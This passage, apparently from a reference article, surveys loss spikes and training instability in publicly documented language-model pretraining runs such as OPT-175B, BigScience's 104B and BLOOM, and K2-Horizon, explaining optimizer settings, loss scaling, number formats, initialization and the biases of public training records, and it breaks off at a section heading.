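# Loss spikes and training instability in publicly documented language model pretraining runs

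## What a loss spike is and where spikes are recorded

A loss spike is a sudden rise in a language model's training loss, well above its recent level, whether or not the loss comes back down. Spikes happen during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many last a few steps and need no response, but others end in divergence, where the loss does not recover unless engineers intervene. Much of what outsiders know about spikes comes from a few open projects: Meta's OPT-175B, the BigScience collaboration's BLOOM, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, LLM360's K2-65B, the Marin project's 32B model, and PolyPythias, a set of fifty small runs. The numbers in these names refer to parameters, the network's adjustable weights, so OPT-175B has 175 billion parameters.

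### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The cross-entropy loss looks only at the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and averages over N positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

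Here x_t is the token at position t, x_{<t} is all the tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights. The logarithm is natural, so the loss L is in nats. Perplexity is $e^L$, the number of tokens among which a uniform random guess would have the same loss as the model.

A loss of 2.0 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, is realistic for a small model late in training. The AuroraGPT-2B run that Foreman (2026) described for Argonne National Laboratory in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* ended at 2.03. A spike from 2.0 to 4.0 looks modest on a plot, but it raises perplexity more than sevenfold, to about 54.6, and lowers the typical probability on the correct token from 13.5% to 1.8%.

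The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the group behind LLM360, records a much larger jump. The loss of the largest model rose from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. That model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would give a loss of 12.4. The loss briefly exceeded that, which can only happen if the model confidently predicts wrong tokens.

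Absolute losses do not compare well across runs because they depend on the tokenizer and on how predictable the text is. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) compared two Marin models and noted that code, for example, lowers the loss.

### What happens in one training step

Training proceeds in steps. At each one the software draws a batch of text, computes the loss on it, and then computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. OPT-175B used batches of 2 million tokens; the largest K2-Horizon model used about 33.6 million. An optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The usual choice is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. With g_t as the gradient at step t, it does the following for each weight separately:

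$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The first line computes a running average of the gradient, which sets the direction of movement. The second computes a running average of the squared gradient, called the second-moment estimate. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero ($\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, and likewise for v), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the square root of v makes the updates similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. If a weight's gradient were constant, the fraction would be plus or minus one and the weight would move by η at each step, apart from the decay term.

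*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95, so Adam's running averages of the gradient and squared gradient cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. These averages form the numerator and denominator of each update. When gradients suddenly grow, the denominator catches up more slowly than the numerator, and this lag is one proposed cause of spikes.

The learning rate η scales every update. Teams nearly always begin with a warmup, raising η from near zero while the running averages are still based on little data. The OPT-175B team raised η to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps and planned to lower it gradually to a tenth of that. For the largest K2-Horizon model, η stayed at its peak of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the rest of each pretraining phase.

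Weight decay, the last term of the update, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With OPT-175B's λ of 0.1, weights shrink by 0.0012% per step at peak learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter moved this term outside the fraction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the term were inside the fraction, weights with large gradients would shrink less than the others.

Gradient clipping limits the effect of a single batch with an unusually large gradient. The software computes the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared components. If the norm exceeds a threshold c, the software multiplies the whole gradient by c divided by the norm. With a threshold of 1.0 and a norm of 4, every component drops to a quarter of its size and the direction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues clipped at 1.0 and, for part of the run, at 0.3. In *K2-Horizon*,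 a threshold of 1.0 took effect on about 1.5% of the largest model's steps in its first phase and 0.5% in its second. Clipping happens before the gradient enters the optimizer's two averages, so it limits what one batch can contribute to them, but it does not cap the update norm, the size of the weight change after the division.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run at one step. According to Foreman, a full checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer's averages, the random-number generator's state, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and the data, and it takes up 232 gigabytes for a 20-billion-parameter model. A rollback restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's engineers did this for about 20 spikes in PaLM 540B, each time going back about 100 steps and skipping the data that had been in use.

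A random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It determines the initial weights and, usually, the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed show how much of an outcome is due to chance. Reusing the seed also lets a team replay a stretch of training. The jump to 18 in K2-Horizon led to ten such replays from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there, within a few steps of one another. A replay from an earlier checkpoint, at step 196,000, went through the same stretch without a spike. This suggests that the saved state, and not only the training text, contributed to the spikes.

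### Five events that a log can mix up

Most teams spot spikes by looking at the curve. The K2 Team's previous report, *K2-V2* (2025), gave a rule instead, and K2-Horizon reused it. For the loss y_t, take the median over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, written $\tilde y_t$, and the median absolute deviation from it, MAD_t. Then

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \tilde y_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

counts how many typical fluctuations the current loss lies above its recent level. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Anything above 5 counts as a spike. The rule is sensitive. One single-step K2-Horizon spike took the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 and scored about 15, so at that point in the run a rise of some 0.06 nats would already have crossed the threshold.

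That single-step rise is the simplest kind of event, **a spike that recovers**. In the first phase of the same run, half the episodes in the final model's history lasted four steps or fewer. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), a gallery of loss curves largely from BigScience and its successors, separates fast recoveries from slow ones. LLM360 instead distinguishes benign spikes, which recover unaided, from malignant ones, which need intervention.

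**A spike that settles at a higher loss** is easier to miss. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes such spikes in the training of MIST, a family of chemistry models, and calls them "irreversible steps". Training continued, but the loss did not come back down by itself, and the model failed to converge. The K2 rule would flag the start of such a step but stop flagging it once the new level fills half the trailing window, because the median then rises to that level and z returns to normal.

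**Slow divergence**, in which the loss turns upward and keeps rising without a jump, may never trigger a spike detector. Bekman and Foreman show this in several attempts to train a 104-billion-parameter model. Whether a failure looks slow or sudden depends on which quantity is measured. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied what they named time-bomb spikes, which arrive abruptly after long training and end the run. In these runs, rounding error in the model's output layer had been growing rapidly before the loss visibly changed.

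**Restarts after hardware failure** are unrelated to learning but common in training logs. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts from hardware faults during OPT-175B's two months of training and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. They reported these separately from loss divergences. For Meta's later Llama 3 405B, Foreman cites 419 failures in 54 days. In the raw metrics, a restart looks the same as a rollback after a spike, because in both cases the run repeats a range of step numbers. Even careful reports may not separate the two. *K2-Horizon* groups its resumptions by how far back they went, regardless of cause. Of the largest model's 40 longer rollbacks, 35 followed a spike.

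The last of the five is **a shift caused by a change in the data**. Partway through pretraining, the K2-Horizon team switched its largest model to a new data mixture. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the old mixture and 1.10 over the first hundred steps of the new one. The team had also discarded the optimizer's averages and begun a new warmup, so the data may not account for the whole jump. But the loss was still 0.98 after 240,000 steps, which a disturbed optimizer is unlikely to explain. Data changes can also lower the loss, as both changes did in AuroraGPT-2B. Without a note of when the mixture changed, a reader could mistake a rise for damage or a drop for a burst of learning.

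### Kinds of public record

Daily logbooks are the most candid source because they preserve failed attempts and what people believed before they knew the outcome. But the explanations in them are guesses made under pressure. Engineers trying to save a run often change several things at once and seldom go back to find out which change worked. Meta released its full notes on OPT-175B, including a logbook that, according to the web page *OPT-175B*, is 114 pages long and covers the engineers on call from November 2021 to January 2022. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six projects with public logbooks or chronicles, all from 2021 to 2023.

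Technical reports are written after the run. They give settings, definitions and counts, which logbooks often lack, but they leave out detail. Zhang and colleagues cover the divergences of OPT-175B in a paragraph or two and refer readers to the logbook for the details. An accurate summary can also mislead, because a run can be seriously unstable without any loss spikes. The abstract for a talk in AI Council's *Model Systems* describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, as trained with "zero loss spikes", and a few lines later mentions six changes that the team made at once when part of the model began to collapse mid-run.

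Live dashboards record a run as it happens, which removes some of the hindsight from the record. BigScience (2022) put BLOOM's training metrics online during the run. For its 535-billion-parameter model, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, the Marin team streamed the metrics and published a forecast of the loss in advance. Dial's account of the run plots the loss at every logged step and marks the changes of data and context length. A dashboard shows when a spike occurred and how high it went, but gives little indication of its cause or seriousness. According to Marin's retrospective, when the team's earlier 32B model began to spike in public view, some outsiders told the team that the run was doomed and others that the curve looked acceptable. A single averaged curve can also hide spikes that occur on only one kind of data. IDEFICS-80B trained on two kinds of data and logged their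 losses separately, and Bekman and Foreman point to spikes that appeared in only one of them.

Released checkpoints are the only record that lets outsiders run new experiments, such as comparing a model from before a spike with one from after it. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but generally kept only one every 5,000 steps, so a four-step spike will almost always fall between two kept checkpoints. Those checkpoints can reveal only a lasting effect. Unusually, LLM360 published K2-65B checkpoints from inside two spikes, along with normal ones for comparison, according to the model card for *k2 loss spikes*. New checkpoint suites are still being released. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announced five small models with their intermediate checkpoints.

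All of this evidence comes from teams that chose to publish. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), all ten companies examined in the index's first edition, in 2023, were opaque about their training data and computing costs, and the K2 Team has complained that training dynamics at the frontier have become "black boxes". Open teams are therefore over-represented, and they are not a random sample. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin had one full-time employee and borrowed, interruptible hardware when it launched its 32B run. Well-funded laboratories may see fewer spikes, or they may see as many and not report them.

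A second bias arises within the open projects because published curves usually omit the branches of training that teams abandon after a rollback. K2-Horizon is unusual in reporting spikes on both the surviving and abandoned branches. In the first phase of training its largest model, 83 spike episodes occurred on the surviving branch and 184 on abandoned ones, so the surviving branch's curve omits 69% of them. The omitted share was 21% for the 7B model in the same family and 0.4% for the 3.7B, so no standard factor can correct for the bias.

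The loss curve is an incomplete guide to a model's abilities. *K2-V2* describes rolling back wide spikes because they had sometimes hurt performance on later tasks. But the 3.7B K2-Horizon model dropped about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at one checkpoint in the training stage after pretraining, with no spike in the loss. It had recovered by the next evaluation. So even when the loss returns to its old level after a spike, the spike may have changed what the model learned rather than only interrupting the learning.

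## OPT-175B: divergences handled by lowering the learning rate and restarting

Meta's researchers trained OPT-175B to match OpenAI's GPT-3 in size and quality and to let other researchers study it. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months, according to Teague's unofficial minutes of a talk by Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author (*Has It Trained Yet?*, 2022). The engineers planned to train on 300 billion tokens, which would have taken about 33 days on the 992 NVIDIA A100s they ended up using if nothing had gone wrong, but training took about two months.

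The engineers spent the first month on roughly ten false starts, which Zhang listed by number at a Stanford seminar in March 2023 (announced in Fu, 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). Run 11 was meant to be the actual training run, but it started with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the rate to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, lowered the clipping threshold in stages from 2.5 to 1.0, tried skipping batches with large gradients, changed β₂ and the weight decay, and replaced the GELU activation function with the simpler ReLU. The run then kept going, but they could not tell whether the model was learning anything. In mid-November 2021 they began run 12, which became OPT-175B, with settings as close as possible to those of GPT-3 and of Megatron, NVIDIA's code for training large models.

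OPT-175B's planned peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ was twice GPT-3's and higher than the 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ that Zhang and colleagues list for the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. But size and learning rate alone do not explain the instability, because according to Teague, the 66B model was even less stable than the 175B.

The team had also tried to prevent instability by filtering the training data. Zhang and colleagues used only eight subsets of the Pile, a public collection of text datasets, including Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and HackerNews. They excluded other subsets because these tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm when training a model with 1.3 billion parameters, or because they were "otherwise deemed unsuitable". The paper does not identify which subsets were excluded for which reason. The 175B model still diverged on the filtered data, and the team did not train one with the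 excluded subsets, so how much the filtering helped is unknown.

The engineers restarted run 12 after both hardware faults and divergences. After a hardware fault, they ran diagnostics, took suspect machines out of service and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. The 35 or more manual restarts reported in the paper were of this kind, and the team replaced over 100 machines during training. After a divergence, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and usually changed a setting. The paper gives no count of these restarts, and they cannot be counted from Zhang's run numbers, because a new number could mean a lost GPU, a hung job or a diverging loss. Her list goes from 12.00 to at least 12.53, and system problems account for most of the first fifteen entries. From run 12.42 onward, the list includes five cuts to the learning rate and one increase, which is the closest available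 to a count of the later divergences.

### Dynamic loss scaling and its collapse

The team kept the model's weights in FP16, a 16-bit number format that can hold positive numbers from 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 65,504. Gradients often span a wider range, as *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) explains. Those that are too small underflow to zero, and those that are too large overflow to infinity.

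Loss scaling, which Micikevicius and colleagues described in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), shifts the gradients into the usable range. Multiplying the loss by a number S multiplies every gradient by S as well:

$$\nabla_\theta (S \cdot L) = S \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

In the dynamic version, which OPT-175B used, the software adjusts S during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual procedure:

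1. Multiply the loss by S, for example 2¹⁵ (32,768).
2. Compute the gradients in FP16. Each comes out S times its true size.
3. Divide the gradients by S and check them for infinities and invalid numbers.
4. If there are any, skip the step, leaving the weights unchanged, and reduce S.
5. If many steps in a row pass the check, increase S.

When S is 2¹⁵, a gradient component of 2⁻³⁰, which is too small for FP16, is scaled to 2⁻¹⁵, which FP16 can represent. A component of 2 is scaled to 65,536 and overflows. Occasional overflows are normal because the software keeps raising S until one occurs.

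The loss scale S collapses when gradients overflow repeatedly. If each overflow halves S, fifteen in a row reduce it from 2¹⁵ to 1. S falls below 1 only if gradients overflow even without scaling, or if the computation has already produced infinities that no choice of S can remove. Scaling then shrinks gradients instead of enlarging them, and small ones are lost. At an S of 2⁻¹⁰, FP16 loses every component smaller than 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006. Each overflow also makes the software skip a weight update, so a job can keep running and reading data while the model learns nothing.

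*Numbat* (2026) describes a similar freeze in a much smaller project, a machine-learning software stack written from scratch. Training stalled at about a fifth of the target score for 43 passes through the data, or a day and a half, without crashing, and the loss kept falling. The post-mortem found that a flaw in the initial weights had amplified a flaw in where the software switched number formats, and that together they had made the scaler collapse. A control run in 32-bit numbers (FP32) recovered within seven steps, which showed that the number format had turned a brief disturbance into a lasting failure. Nobody ran an FP32 control for OPT-175B, so the number format could have had the same effect there, or the collapse could have been a symptom of another problem.

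OPT-175B also lacked an FP32 master copy of the weights, a safeguard that *Mixed Precision Training* pairs with loss scaling. Zhang and colleagues kept Adam's averages in FP32 but the weights only in FP16. Near 0.006, the standard deviation of OPT's initial weights, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding distorts small updates and erases the smallest. In one experiment in *Mixed Precision Training*, updating FP16 weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms, while using a master copy caused no loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* considers the copy most important in long runs with low learning rates, which fairly describes OPT-175B after its repeated learning rate cuts. However, the OPT paper does not test whether rounding contributed to the divergences.

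According to Teague, Zhang said not using bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range than FP16, was an oversight. Runs can still succeed in FP16, however. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16 and calls loss scaling a standard, mature technique, though the model in its comparison of number formats had only 1.5 billion parameters.

### Choosing a restart point

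Zhang and colleagues saw a correlation between the loss diverging, the scaling factor S crashing to zero, and the norm of the final layer's activations spiking. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for each token (12,288 in OPT-175B), and their norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. It makes sense for these events to coincide, because large activations tend to produce large gradients, which then overflow. The correlation does not show what started the process. According to Teague's minutes, trouble with S often preceded the instabilities in run 12, so it may have been a useful warning whether or not it was a cause.

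The team concluded from this that a good restart point was one where S was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norms would trend downward instead of growing without bound. This is stricter than picking the last checkpoint with a normal loss, because a model's activations can already be growing while its loss still looks normal.

An engineer can look up S in the log, but can confirm the second condition only by training past the restart. If the norms kept climbing, the engineers would have to try again from another restart point, and the failed attempt would drop out of the model's final history. This is a sensible way to rescue a run, but it provides weak evidence about causes, since the surviving branches have falling norms partly because branches with rising norms were discarded.

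The OPT-175B engineers decided manually when to roll back. For *K2-V2*, the K2 Team automated that decision and left narrow spikes alone to save computing time.

### What the engineers changed

The OPT-175B team repeatedly lowered the learning rate in response to divergences. In run 12.42, they cut it from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵ to match GPT-3. Later restarts lowered it to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ and then 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, raised it back to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, and lowered it again to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues report that restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower rate allowed the job to recover, and training finished after about 143,000 steps. The repeated cuts suggest that each one delayed further instability without removing the underlying problem.

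Lowering the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early in training. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all gradients by the same factor leaves the updates almost unchanged. A lower threshold can still help by limiting the influence of batches with unusually large gradients. Suppose several batches have a gradient norm of 0.3 and the next has 0.9. The last gradient enters Adam's averages at three times the size of the others with a threshold of 1.0, but at the same size with a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold can also act as a brief cut in the learning rate. If all gradients had been above 1.0 and pointed the same way, updates would shrink by up to 40% and return to normal within about 100 steps, because one of Adam's two averages adjusts more slowly than the other.

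**Plain SGD** (stochastic gradient descent) moves the weights by the gradient times the learning rate, without Adam's rescaling. The paper covers the experiment in half a sentence, saying that optimization plateaued quickly and the team went back to AdamW. Zhang's list shows that the experiment could have established little. In runs 12.35 to 12.40, the engineers tried to imitate SGD inside Adam. They set ε to 100, so much larger than the second-moment term that every weight had nearly the same divisor, and raised the learning rate a hundredfold to compensate. They also meant to set β₁ to zero, but later found that the change had not taken effect, which invalidated the results. Run 12.41 used real SGD, but it had a bug in the weight decay and a learning rate that was probably too low.

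With gradients clipped at 1.0 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, one SGD step moves the weights a total distance of at most 10⁻⁴. Adam can move each of the 175 billion weights by roughly that amount, for a total distance about 420,000 times as long. SGD would be expected to plateau at anything like Adam's learning rate, so the SGD experiment does not establish whether Adam contributed to the divergences.

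Resetting the loss scalar rescued some diverging runs but not others. It may have worked when the scalar had fallen during a temporary disturbance, and failed when the activations were still growing and soon caused new overflows.

A newer version of Megatron reduced what Zhang and colleagues call pressure on activation norms and sped up training. They do not say which code change was responsible. If the improvement was real, some of the instability came from how the software carried out the computation, and the data and learning rate would not fully explain it.

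### Evidence without a control run

The paper's plot of validation perplexity, measured on text held out from training, shows clear effects from the learning-rate changes. This does not show that the changes fixed the divergences, because lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss in a stable run too. Smaller steps make the weights fluctuate less.

To isolate the effect of lowering the learning rate, the team would have needed to restart from the same checkpoint, with the same data, at the old learning rate. The replays in *K2-Horizon* suggest that restarting from an earlier checkpoint can be enough by itself to get past a divergence. At the planned pace of 143,000 steps in 33 days, replaying 500 steps would have taken the OPT cluster just under three hours. That is a manageable delay for one divergence, but slowly growing activation norms might have required a much longer test, and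 the team was short of time. According to Teague's minutes, it had no formal process for systematic experiments and settled most decisions by debate. In the abstract for the Stanford talk, which Fu posted, Zhang concedes that experimentation at this scale looks "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to test every choice.

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) includes the kind of control comparison that OPT-175B lacked. Each experiment pairs a normal run with one in which a controller can reject harmful updates and restore an earlier state. Both runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, and the pairs cover 20 random seeds. But the runs last only 250 steps, and the experimenters induce the instability by multiplying the gradients by 300 for ten steps. The experiments can therefore show whether a recovery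 method works on a known fault, but they cannot identify the fault in OPT-175B.

*Interactive Training* (2025) presents a system for adjusting training runs while they are in progress. It cites OPT as an example of heavy manual intervention and notes that different experts might intervene differently and get different models. The system logs every intervention so that others can replay the run, whereas OPT's logbook is a written account. OPT's final trajectory joins segments from several branches, and a method that looks for stages of learning could mistake a learning-rate cut in it for a change in the model's development.

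The finished model performed about as well as GPT-3 on average when prompts contained no worked examples, and worse when they did. Without an OPT-175B run free of divergences for comparison, neither result can be attributed to the divergences or to how the team handled them.

Xia and colleagues came closest to testing whether the divergences affected what OPT-175B learned, though they were studying other questions. For *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), they obtained intermediate checkpoints of six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Validation perplexity roughly followed a power law in compute. They also found that models at equal perplexity had improved most on a similar subset of tokens, whatever their size. If the divergences had badly distorted what the 175B model learned, it might have stood out in that comparison, so the result is mild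 evidence against a large distortion.

This is mild evidence at most, because matching models by perplexity is very different from comparing one model just before and just after a divergence. The six sizes also leave out the 66B model, which Zhang reportedly found the least stable. Xia and colleagues chose OPT partly for its "controlled pre-training procedures". The tokenizer and training data were controlled, but batch sizes and step counts differed between models, and engineers changed the 175B model's learning rate by hand. These differences could affect findings about timing. For example, all the models learned early on to give more probability to grammatical text containing hallucinations, and only the larger ones later reversed this. A learning-rate cut or a rollback could have changed when the 175B model did so, and a comparison across sizes cannot separate that from the effect of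 scale.

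## BigScience 104B and BLOOM-176B: a failed run and the stable one that followed

BigScience was an open collaboration that grew out of the company Hugging Face and the French language-technology community. Its main product was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. In 2021, before training BLOOM, BigScience's engineers spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model that kept diverging. According to BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, the 104B was an unmodified GPT-2 design with an extra-wide hidden size (the number of values the network keeps for each token), a difficult case the team chose deliberately to learn about instabilities.

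BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022 and took about three and a half months. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports only one loss spike, from which the model recovered quickly. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* puts the recovery at 200 steps, or a little under six hours of training at full batch size.

Descriptions of BLOOM as a run with frequent spikes do not fit either account. They may come from confusion with an earlier 13-billion-parameter BigScience model, whose loss curve has many large spikes. However, both accounts come from BLOOM's own team, and neither defines a spike. Applying the K2 Team's median rule to the metrics BigScience released might flag more than one spike.

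| | 104B (2021) | BLOOM-176B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | NVIDIA V100 | NVIDIA A100 |
| 16-bit number format | FP16 | bfloat16 |
| Hidden size | 11,600 | 14,336 |
| Peak learning rate | 6 × 10⁻⁵, later 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adam's β₂ | 0.999, later 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of initial weights | 0.02, later 0.006 | 0.0048 |
| LayerNorm after the embedding | only in later experiments | from the start |
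| Training text | poorly cleaned | heavily filtered |
| Outcome | repeated divergence | one spike, which recovered |

### Attempts to rescue the 104B

Halving the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ was one of the more successful attempts. In *lessons learned*, the engineers called it fruitful, but the run still had a huge loss spike at iteration 11,500. Recovering took about 2,000 iterations, roughly 15% of all those completed by then. The engineers put the experiment on hold and tried other things. Its log files, in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs*, date from 18 October to 1 November 2021. BLOOM later trained without trouble at the original 6 × 10⁻⁵, so that rate was not too high for every model of this size.

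When training continued through a spike, some runs returned to their old loss after 2,000 iterations and then proceeded normally, but the engineers noted that most did not recover.

The alternative was to roll back and skip data, and the notes include the command for skipping iterations 8,401 to 8,800. This could get a run past an unstable stretch, but *BLOOM* reports that the 104B run usually failed again later after being rewound.

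The engineers also tried changing the random seed, which usually just moved the problem elsewhere. They thought a new seed might work where skipping data did, which is plausible because both methods change the text that follows the checkpoint. The result is little help in identifying the cause, because a bad batch of text would produce a spike wherever reshuffling put it, while a model already close to failing would soon spike on some other batch. To distinguish these explanations, the team would have had to feed the suspect text to a healthy checkpoint.

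Outsiders can read some of the training text, because BigScience's *misc-test-data* contains the data from around one 104B "glitch", with separate files for the first and second time it happened. The files are 9 and 27 megabytes, too large to read closely in full. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* attributes most spikes to pockets of bad data, but warns that the batch just before a spike usually looks normal because the problem has often been developing for many steps.

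Several other changes did not help:

- **Lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.95.** This shortens the memory of Adam's second-moment estimate from about 1,000 steps to 20, so the estimate catches up sooner when gradients grow.
- **A longer warmup.**
- **Curriculum learning**, in which the model starts on easier material, often shorter sequences.
- **A different ratio of width to depth.** The 104B's size implies about 64 layers, or 181 units of width per layer. BLOOM had 205, so it was even wider for its depth.
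- **A safer way to compute attention.** Attention compares tokens by multiplying vectors called queries and keys and dividing the result by a constant. Corby Rosset proposed dividing the queries and keys first. The answer is mathematically the same, but the intermediate numbers are smaller and less likely to overflow in FP16. With vectors of 128 entries, a product that would have reached 100,000, which is over FP16's limit, comes out at about 8,800.

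*BLOOM* adds that changes to weight decay and gradient clipping did not help either. These failures are weaker evidence against the changes than they seem, because a run with two serious faults may not visibly improve when only one is fixed. The BLOOM team seems to have allowed for this, since it kept β₂ at 0.95 even though that change had not stabilized the 104B run.

### Smaller initial weights

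Before training, the software sets a network's weights to random values, usually centred on zero, and Megatron's default standard deviation for them was 0.02. *tr11 176B ML*, BigScience's specification for BLOOM, reports that the 104B model could not get past its first few thousand iterations until the engineers realised that this value was far too large.

They first used a formula from the paper *Transformers without Tears*, where h is the hidden size:

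$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5h}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5 \times 11600}} \approx 0.0059$$

The 5h comes from the network's feed-forward layers, which have h inputs and 4h outputs. The engineers rounded the result up to 0.006. For BLOOM they switched to a formula from a 530-billion-parameter model trained by Microsoft and NVIDIA, because it gave an even smaller value:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3h}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3 \times 14336}} \approx 0.0048$$

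About half of the drop from 0.0059 to 0.0048 comes from the new formula and half from BLOOM's greater width.

At a fixed σ, the variance of a layer's outputs grows with its width. Each output is a sum of h inputs multiplied by their weights, so if the inputs are independent and have a variance of one, the output's variance is hσ². With a σ of 0.02, this is 0.31 in the smallest GPT-2, which has a hidden size of 768, and 4.64 in the 104B. Attention queries and keys are both layer outputs, so the 104B's attention scores start with a standard deviation of 4.64. Each token's attention then goes almost entirely to a few other tokens chosen by chance. The two formulas reduce hσ² to 0.4 and 0.33, close to its value in the smallest GPT-2.

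Megatron initializes the last matrix in each attention and feed-forward block with an even smaller standard deviation, σ/√(2L), where L is the number of layers. Every block adds its output to a running total, and the division stops that total from growing with depth. For BLOOM's 70 layers, the divisor is about 12.

Smaller initial weights are one of the better-supported explanations for BLOOM's stability, because the engineers could compare 104B experiments before and after the change. This was not a controlled test, however, and large initial weights explain only the early failures. The run that spiked at iteration 11,500 presumably started with the smaller weights, since it was already well past the point where the large ones had stopped earlier attempts. Most of the reduction in initial weight size therefore came before BLOOM, and it did not prevent the 104B from failing. *Avoiding, Recovering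 From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) gives the engineer's own judgement that initialization was one of the crucial reasons for BLOOM's stability, but surely not the only one.

### bfloat16 in place of FP16

FP16 and bfloat16 (bf16) both use 16 bits, but they divide them differently between the exponent, which sets the range, and the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16 uses 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction, while bf16 uses 8 and 7. This gives bf16 about the same range as 32-bit numbers, up to roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, whereas the largest FP16 value is 65,504. In FP16, 256 × 256 overflows. (Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives 255 × 255 as an overflow, but that product is 65,025, which fits.) In bf16, even 10,000 × 10,000 does not overflow, and training does not need the loss scaling that collapsed in OPT-175B.

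bf16 is less precise than FP16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, while neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Hugging Face argues that this is acceptable because training steps are already inexact, and later steps correct a slightly wrong direction.

At full batch size, each of the eight copies of BLOOM added up gradients from 128 small batches before every weight update, so rounding errors could accumulate. If each batch contributed about 1 to some component of the gradient, then once the sum passed 64, bf16 could record it only in steps of 0.5, and a contribution of 1.2 would count as 1. To avoid this, Olatunji Ruwase of Microsoft's DeepSpeed team wrote an optimizer that adds up the gradients in 32 bits. Training also used a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

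BigScience's statements about bf16 vary in confidence. *BLOOM* hypothesizes that FP16 caused the 104B's instabilities, then says a few lines later that bf16 "proved to solve the instability problem". Hugging Face calls training huge models in FP16 "a no-no", but says only that it believes bf16, along with other improvements, made BLOOM's training smooth. The teams behind Megatron and DeepSpeed had given the same advice about FP16 after training their 530-billion-parameter model. This is informed opinion from people who had trained very large models, but BigScience reports no experiment that changed only the number format. Such an experiment was not possible on the 104B's V100 GPUs, which do not support bf16.

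BigScience successfully trained smaller models in FP16, including a 13B model and all five of BLOOM's smaller siblings, which ranged from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Around iteration 29,050, the 13B model's loss jumped from 2.8 to 8.7 within about 20 iterations, while the loss scale fell from 65,536 to 4,096. The loss took about 500 iterations to recover, and the team found no definite explanation. The falling loss scale shows that gradients were overflowing, as they did in OPT-175B, but not whether the overflows started the spike. The gradient norm might have helped settle this, but the software evidently did not record it properly, since every log entry around the spike lists it as 0.000. If FP16 caused the 104B run to fail, it did so in combination with the model's size or some other feature.

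### LayerNorm after the embedding

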